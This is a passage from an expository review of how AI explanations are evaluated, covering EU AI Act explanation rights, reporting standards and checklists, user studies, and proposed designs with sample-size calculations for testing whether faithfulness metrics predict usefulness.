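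The suggestion about different personal data is still helpful, because such a statement is easy to test. If an agency says that a customer would have passed with a different address, an official with access to the model can change the address and run the model again, although the customer cannot.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a second right, to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 86 does not define "meaningful". Article 13 requires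 high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Neither article sets a test of faithfulness.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

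It is less clear whether the postponement covers the right to an explanation. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte. Kennedys' analysis of the original proposal, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, describes a delay to Chapter III of the Act, but the right is in Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. On that reading, the right already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

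### What a standard can fix

If the law does not name a test, a technical standard could. Proposals for standards differ in what they would make uniform:

| What the standard fixes | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One definition of faithfulness | How to measure it |
| Reporting | A form that lists a metric's assumptions | Whether the metric is any good |
| Procedure | The replacement values and number of features to remove | What score is good enough |
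| Pass mark | A minimum score | Whether explanations that pass serve their purpose |

Researchers have not yet agreed on vocabulary. In spring 2025, a group of them met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to develop reusable experiments for evaluating explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report the three challenges that the group identified:

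- balancing technical rigour with human needs when deciding which qualities of an explanation to assess;
- developing consistent and reliable metrics for those qualities;
- fitting both the qualities and the metrics to each use.

One participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. The group preferred "fidelity" to "faithfulness", which might suggest belief or trust, and defined fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process. In a talk at the same seminar, Peter Clark called an explanation "faithful" if the model, when questioned, accepts the facts and inferences in it. He said such an explanation shows why a conclusion is valid, but not necessarily what the model did. A refusal letter could therefore meet Clark's definition but not the group's.

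The group also recommended that researchers check an explanation's fidelity and stability before testing it with people. They should measure both how well people think they understand the model and how well they actually do, since a gap between the two can lead them to rely on a system too much or too little.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed a reporting standard called the XAI Evaluation Card, a form that researchers would fill in when they introduce a new metric. The card has 12 fields in four parts. The completed example covers deletion curves, which record how the model's score falls as a tester removes the top-ranked features.

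| Part | Field | Entry for deletion curves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name | Deletion Area Under the Curve |
| | Target property | Faithfulness: whether the model needs the top-ranked features to stay confident |
| | Grounding level | Functionally grounded |
| Scope | Context | Attributions for single predictions on images or text |
| | Assumptions | Removing important features lowers the score, and the replacement values do not break the model |
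| Validation | Code available | Yes, with a link |
| | Evidence | Results depend heavily on the replacement values; computing cost is moderate to high |
| | Gaming risk | A method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| | Known failures | With correlated features, the model may fall back on one that is still present |
| Relationships | Other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness; often used with insertion |
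| | Disagreements | Prefer deletion to insertion when the aim is to find features the model needs |
| | Limitations | May measure how the model copes with missing data; not for use alone |

A reader who sees this card next to a deletion score will know most of the objections to the metric. The gaming-risk field is especially useful because researchers who propose a metric seldom explain how to game it.

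The example also shows that the card needs a field for whether a high or low score is better. The example includes a warning that a misleading method could get a "high" score, but on the usual definition lower is better, because a curve that falls quickly has a small area under it. The card also has no field for a pass mark. Because it accompanies the paper that introduces a metric, it would not record the replacement values that later researchers choose, which strongly affect the result according to the card's own entry.

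The card does not require any particular metric or evidence, and researchers can mark a field as not applicable if they say why. They could therefore complete the card honestly for a metric that does not work. The card would help readers notice this only if the researchers know their metric's faults and are willing to list them.

### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions for any paper on explainability. Unlike the card, these cover the explanation method as well as its evaluation:

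1. **Definition.** Does the paper say precisely what it aims to explain? "The smallest change that would reverse the refusal" is precise, while "human-understandable concepts" is not unless the paper defines a concept.
2. **Falsifiable claims.** Could an experiment prove the main claim wrong?
3. **Faithfulness.** Does the paper test the explanations against the model's behaviour, with a test that matches its aim? A convincing picture does not count.
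4. **Application.** Is there a concrete use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. **Evaluation in context.** Did the intended users try the explanations in the intended setting? If that is impossible, the paper can use an automated metric that earlier experiments have shown to predict success on the task.

They accept that a single paper may not meet all five, but point to existing work that meets each one.

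Some of the questions would change practice more than others. In their own survey of recent papers, 56% already claimed to test faithfulness, so most authors could answer yes to the third question without doing anything new. The checklist leaves reviewers to judge whether the test suited the aim. Answering yes to the fifth question would be much harder, since only 11% of the papers included any user study.

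### Shared software and formal standards

Software can standardise procedure, because everyone who runs the same code with the same settings calculates a metric in the same way. Quantus, an open-source library, collects more than 30 metrics for neural network explanations, including tests of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. OpenXAI combines datasets, trained models, explanation methods and metrics. Shanklin and colleagues analyse two of OpenXAI's metrics, PGI and PGU. PGI tests whether the prediction moves when the top-ranked features are changed, while PGU tests whether it stays the same when the other features are changed. These are different claims, as with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so two people who choose different metrics can use the same software correctly and still rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

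Among documents from the formal standards bodies, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes objectives and approaches for making AI systems explainable, and IEEE 2894 (2024) is a guide to an architectural framework for doing so. IEEE 7001 (2021) comes closer to setting a pass mark, because it defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. These levels depend mainly on the kinds of information and explanation a system offers, so a system could reach a high level by answering users' questions about its behaviour even if some of its answers were wrong.

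There is little evidence that common standards have changed practice. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest ways to encourage use of their card, such as adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already require, starting with workshops, and having a language model draft the factual fields. They report no use of it so far. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 people who had used explanation methods named 40 different ones. Only three of the 34 gave regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides little evidence about explanations written to meet a legal duty.

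### Would a fixed metric help?

US and EU law both prohibit false explanations, so *Bridging the Gap in XAI* goes too far in arguing that without agreed metrics, auditors have to accept any explanation. But there is no agreed measurement that an auditor could cite when a notice seems to name the wrong reasons, or that a lender could use to prove it has done careful work.

One objection to a standard is that companies would learn to score well without giving better explanations. The gaming risk on the card for deletion curves shows how. But companies can also exploit the lack of a standard. The lender with the scorecard can calculate its reasons by both official methods and send whichever is less embarrassing, which a fixed procedure would prevent. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this kind of ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are difficult to contest.

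The objection that one metric cannot suit every use is harder to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a universal benchmark because tasks, users and measures of success differ between fields. The bank's procedure shows that even one legal document can have conflicting purposes. A notice is meant to discourage discrimination, so it must state what drove the decision. It is also meant to help the applicant correct mistakes, so it must identify changes that would affect the outcome. In the example with four factors, those aims can lead the bank to give different reasons.

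This is a reason to set standards for particular uses rather than a general faithfulness score. For credit notices, a regulator could specify the reference profile and how to treat joint effects, and require lenders to record both before they process any applications. It could then take a sample of refusals, change the named factors to the reference profile's values and measure how far each applicant's credit score moves. The regulator could do all this without a pass mark. To set one, it would also need to know how low a test result can be before notices start to mislead applicants.

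## Studies that have not been done

The most important gap in the evidence is how an explanation's test score relates to what people do with the explanation. Several research teams have studied this, but on simplified tasks.

### Where tests are scarce

For each of their 41 groups of automated metrics, Dembinsky and colleagues recorded which types of explanation the group had been used to test and judged which other types it could suit if adapted.

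| Type of explanation | Groups with published use | Further groups that could be adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 25 | 0 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 10 |
| Simple models that imitate the original | 11 | 10 |
| Concepts | 6 | 16 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 15 |

The right-hand column lists work that nobody had reported doing. Fifteen groups of metrics could suit all five types, but researchers rarely try a metric on more than one or two.

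Metrics are also spread unevenly across properties. Counting partial matches, 21 groups measure fidelity, 12 plausibility, six continuity, five parsimony, three consistency, two coverage and one efficiency. The low count for efficiency matters less than it seems to, because running time is easy to measure. Dembinsky and colleagues found no metric for portability, the range of models on which a method works. They treat it as a description of the method, which a developer could provide by listing the models on which the method ran.

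The gap is more serious for concept-based explanations because much of the current research is about them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 31% of recent papers were about concept-based explanations, including SAEs, and 18% were about feature attribution. Only 2% were about data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Fewer than 1% showed an application to speech or audio, but the survey covered three general machine learning conferences, so it would have missed work that audio researchers publish elsewhere.

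Some of these gaps are closing. Dembinsky and colleagues last searched the databases in January 2025, and researchers have since published many of the tests of written explanations and SAEs described earlier. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a chapter on data attribution.

Experiments with intended users are also appearing, but they cover few of the purposes of explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that decision support was the most common use. Only one study had health experts audit a model for problematic behaviour, and none tested whether explanations help people get the behaviour they want from a system. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test with intended users in which 11 participants found the explanations useful and five said they were more willing to act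 on the AI's advice. A few did not notice the explanations. These results are about acceptance and do not show whether the schedules improved.

### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

Two studies from 2021 suggested that automatic metrics may not predict how much an explanation helps people. In experiments with 1,150 people, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that none of the faithfulness metrics tested predicted when an attribution method would be useful. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how accurately people and an AI system classified images together. But the methods in such comparisons also differ in appearance and complexity, and people can often recognise the object in a picture without any explanation.

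Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven metrics with ratings from 167 people. Across 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with overall quality (r = 0.31). It measures whether the altered case lies closer to examples of its new class than to other classes. Several other metrics correlated negatively with ratings for explanations about mushrooms but positively for explanations about obesity. The paper describes a scale on which 1 is the best rating and does not mention reversing it, so it is unclear which explanations people preferred. The sample was also small, because the relevant sample size is the number of explanations, not the number of raters. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

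Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing study in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted that stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it partly missed the stretch. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

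| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold below which further errors make little difference. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so scores had almost no room to fall below 54.4%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected, and by the same kind of calculation they used, they would have needed about 125 people per group to detect a 6.5-point difference reliably.

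Even with perfect explanations, many people performed close to chance. People also judged their own understanding poorly, since 37% of those with the worst explanations still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the best.

This experiment isolates the effect of correctness, which the earlier ones could not do. However, it used no real model or explanation method, and the participants had no stake in the task. A bank could not use the results to decide whether a score of 0.8 on its own faithfulness metric is good enough.

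### Task-grounded objective evaluation

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a way to connect scores to benefits, called task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers choose a task and test whether a metric predicts how well people do that task with the explanations. They treat the claim that a property such as stability is useful as a hypothesis about the task. If the metric predicts performance, developers can use it to screen new methods for that task without running an experiment each time. Moshkovitz and colleagues see this as a cheaper complement to experiments with people, not a full replacement.

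For the loan officers, the study could work like this:

1. **Choose a task that leaves room for improvement.** The calculation by Guo and colleagues can check this in advance. In their example of deciding on a biopsy, perfect use of the patient's information would improve the average payoff by about 25%.
2. **Choose methods across the metric's range.** The researchers score many explanation methods on past loan applications and pick five, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. They add random explanations as a placebo.
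3. **Make the explanations look alike.** Each one names three factors in the same layout, so that officers respond to the content and not the design.
4. **Assign officers at random.** Every officer sees the model's recommendation, and the groups differ only in the explanation.
5. **State the prediction beforehand.** For example, officers with the highest-scoring method will judge 75% of applications correctly, and officers with the lowest-scoring method 70%.

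The metric would fail if the two groups did about equally well and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of five points.

The researchers should not rely on a correlation between the five methods' scores and their results, because a metric unrelated to usefulness would rank all five correctly by chance one time in 120. Comparing the top and bottom groups is a stronger test. The researchers could also damage one good method's explanations in steps, as Baer and colleagues did, so that only correctness changes.

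The participants should be working loan officers, because results from other groups may not apply to them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. So a metric that predicts which explanations help students might not predict which ones help experts.

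### How many people the study needs

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ in the share of correct decisions, each group needs about this many independent decisions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% therefore requires 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per group.

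Decisions by the same officer are not independent, because a careful officer tends to be right more often across all applications. If each officer makes m decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. The table shows how many officers each group would need.

| ρ | 30 decisions each | 300 decisions each |
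|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 102 | 67 |
| 0.10 | 163 | 129 |

If ρ is 0.05, having each officer make ten times as many decisions reduces the number of officers needed by only about a third, and each group needs at least 62 officers however many decisions they make. Having each officer work with both kinds of explanation would reduce this number, but what officers learned from the first kind could affect how they used the second.

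Testing whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes is even harder. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of applications, and better explanations raise the share of its errors that officers correct from 40% to 45%. Detecting this increase takes about 1,530 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each group, which means about 7,650 decisions per group in total.

### Five further studies

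Parts of the following studies exist, but the full designs would answer questions that the work described so far leaves open.

| Study | Question | Result that would count against the method or metric |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Do published explanations of models hold up when another team tests them? | The predicted effect disappears on new inputs, or random circuits produce it too |
| Long-term use | Do explanations still help after months of work? | The first gain fades, or staff do worse when they lose the explanations |
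| AI agents | Can a reviewer use an agent's explanation to find the step that went wrong? | Reviewers do as well with the log alone |
| Gaming | Can a developer raise a metric's score without improving the explanations? | The score rises while explanations get less accurate |
| Transfer | Do methods that win on artificial benchmarks also win on ordinary models? | Benchmark rank does not predict success on ordinary models |

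**Replication.** A new team would draw 30 published circuits and feature explanations at random. For each one, the team would agree with the original researchers on a prediction, such as how far accuracy will fall when a circuit is disabled, and then test it on new inputs. The team should not have to find the same circuit again, since several circuits can produce the same behaviour. If 15 of the 30 predictions held, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 33% to 67%. That range is wide, but it would show whether failures are common.

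**Long-term use.** People may come to ignore explanations, or depend on them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others start or stop at different, randomly assigned times. A bank could use the same design for explanations, with every officer keeping the model's recommendations throughout. Suppose it got these results in the final month:

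| Explanations before the final month | Explanations in the final month | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | Yes | 72% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

Explanations have an immediate benefit of 5 points, but habituation (getting used to them) reduces it to 2. Officers who lose the explanations do 4 points worse than those who never had them, which suggests that their own skills have declined. A one-afternoon experiment would have measured only the immediate effect.

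A long study still needs a comparison like this. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team for 18 months as it developed a medical AI system, but only three clinicians tested the system. To protect patients, the team showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided on treatment, so the study could not show whether the system improved those decisions.

The bank should also record whether officers open the explanations. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination. This avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial.

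**AI agents.** An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. A mortgage agent might collect documents, request a credit report, calculate what the applicant can afford and make a decision. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments and lists explanations for agents, along with long-term effects, among the main directions for future research.

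If an agent explains each step correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it has only a 45% chance of explaining all 40 steps of a task correctly. Researchers could plant one fault at a known step, such as a tool that returns the wrong income, and rerun the task without it to confirm that the fault changed the decision. They could then give reviewers either the full log alone or the full log with the agent's explanation, and measure how often and how quickly each group finds the fault. Some of the explanations should place the fault at the wrong step, to test whether a fluent explanation leads reviewers away from the right one.

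**Gaming.** Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers could measure this effect by paying a team to raise a metric's score by any means. The test would use models with a known mechanism, so that researchers could check the explanations against the right answer as the score rose. A metric that stayed accurate under light but not heavy optimisation might still suit research, where nobody is trying hard to cheat, but be unsafe as a legal standard.

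The earlier proposal for a benchmark suite included a basic version of the transfer test, which compares two rankings of explanation methods, but one comparison would not be enough. With ten methods, the Spearman correlation between the rankings has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so researchers would have to repeat the test on many tasks and models.

Results from experiments with people may also not transfer to real models. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment always followed the correct rule, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. Real models can follow a wrong rule. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice a flawed model when its explanation accurately describes the flaw.

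### Why these studies are rare

Studies with people need not be very expensive if they are simple, although Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that time and expense lead machine learning researchers to avoid them. Baer and colleagues paid their 200 participants £3 each, or £600 before any fees. Specialists' time costs far more. The study of loan officers would need two groups of 102 officers, with each officer assessing 30 applications at five minutes each. That adds up to 510 hours of working time, and few banks could spare that many officers.

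Companies have the staff to run large trials during normal work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent. The trial did not test explanations, and it lasted only 17 days. Alibaba gave the system to everyone the next day, which left no comparison group for measuring long-term effects. Companies also have little reason to publish a finding that their explanations do not help.

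Outside researchers, by contrast, may want to publish such a finding but lack the users and often the models. Replications and gaming studies need no users and can run on open models, so lack of access does not explain why they are uncommon. Publishing incentives probably matter more. Most papers at the main conferences propose a new method, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say reviewers need to start treating evaluation design as a contribution in its own right.

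### Definitions first, or more methods?

Researchers disagree about whether to do this work now or keep developing methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to prioritize definitions and standards of evaluation. They do not call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research that studies a model's internals purely for scientific understanding. They argue that results do not build on each other without an agreed aim. When two attribution methods contradict each other, no experiment can settle which is right unless someone has defined what an attribution should measure.

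They also consider arguments against their position. One is that many current methods are broken, so researchers should replace these methods rather than waste effort building theories on them. They reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods, not just theorems about existing ones. Another is that new methods give practitioners something useful now, while theory may take years. They accept this but think stronger foundations would save more effort in the long run.

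The third argument is that deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why, so explainability might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that explainability has no measure of progress like prediction scores. This is persuasive, but it supports better measurement more than definitions. Deep learning did not need a definition of intelligence because it had test data and a score that people cared about.

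Definitions alone may not help much. Moshkovitz and colleagues present counterfactuals as a well-defined type of explanation, but in Liedeker and colleagues' study, neither the number nor the size of the changes in a counterfactual was consistently related to how people rated it.

Research on models' internal workings is similarly split. Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" approach, which judges methods by how well they work on practical tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which aims to understand the mechanism completely. The pragmatic approach can produce measurable results without a general theory of explanation, but a method can succeed at a task even if its account of the model is false.

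The study of loan officers could begin before this dispute is settled. It requires a precise claim about what each explanation means, a metric that tests that claim and a task with known outcomes, but not a definition of explanation that covers every method. Developers could keep building methods in the meantime, and each new one would give the researchers another metric score to study.
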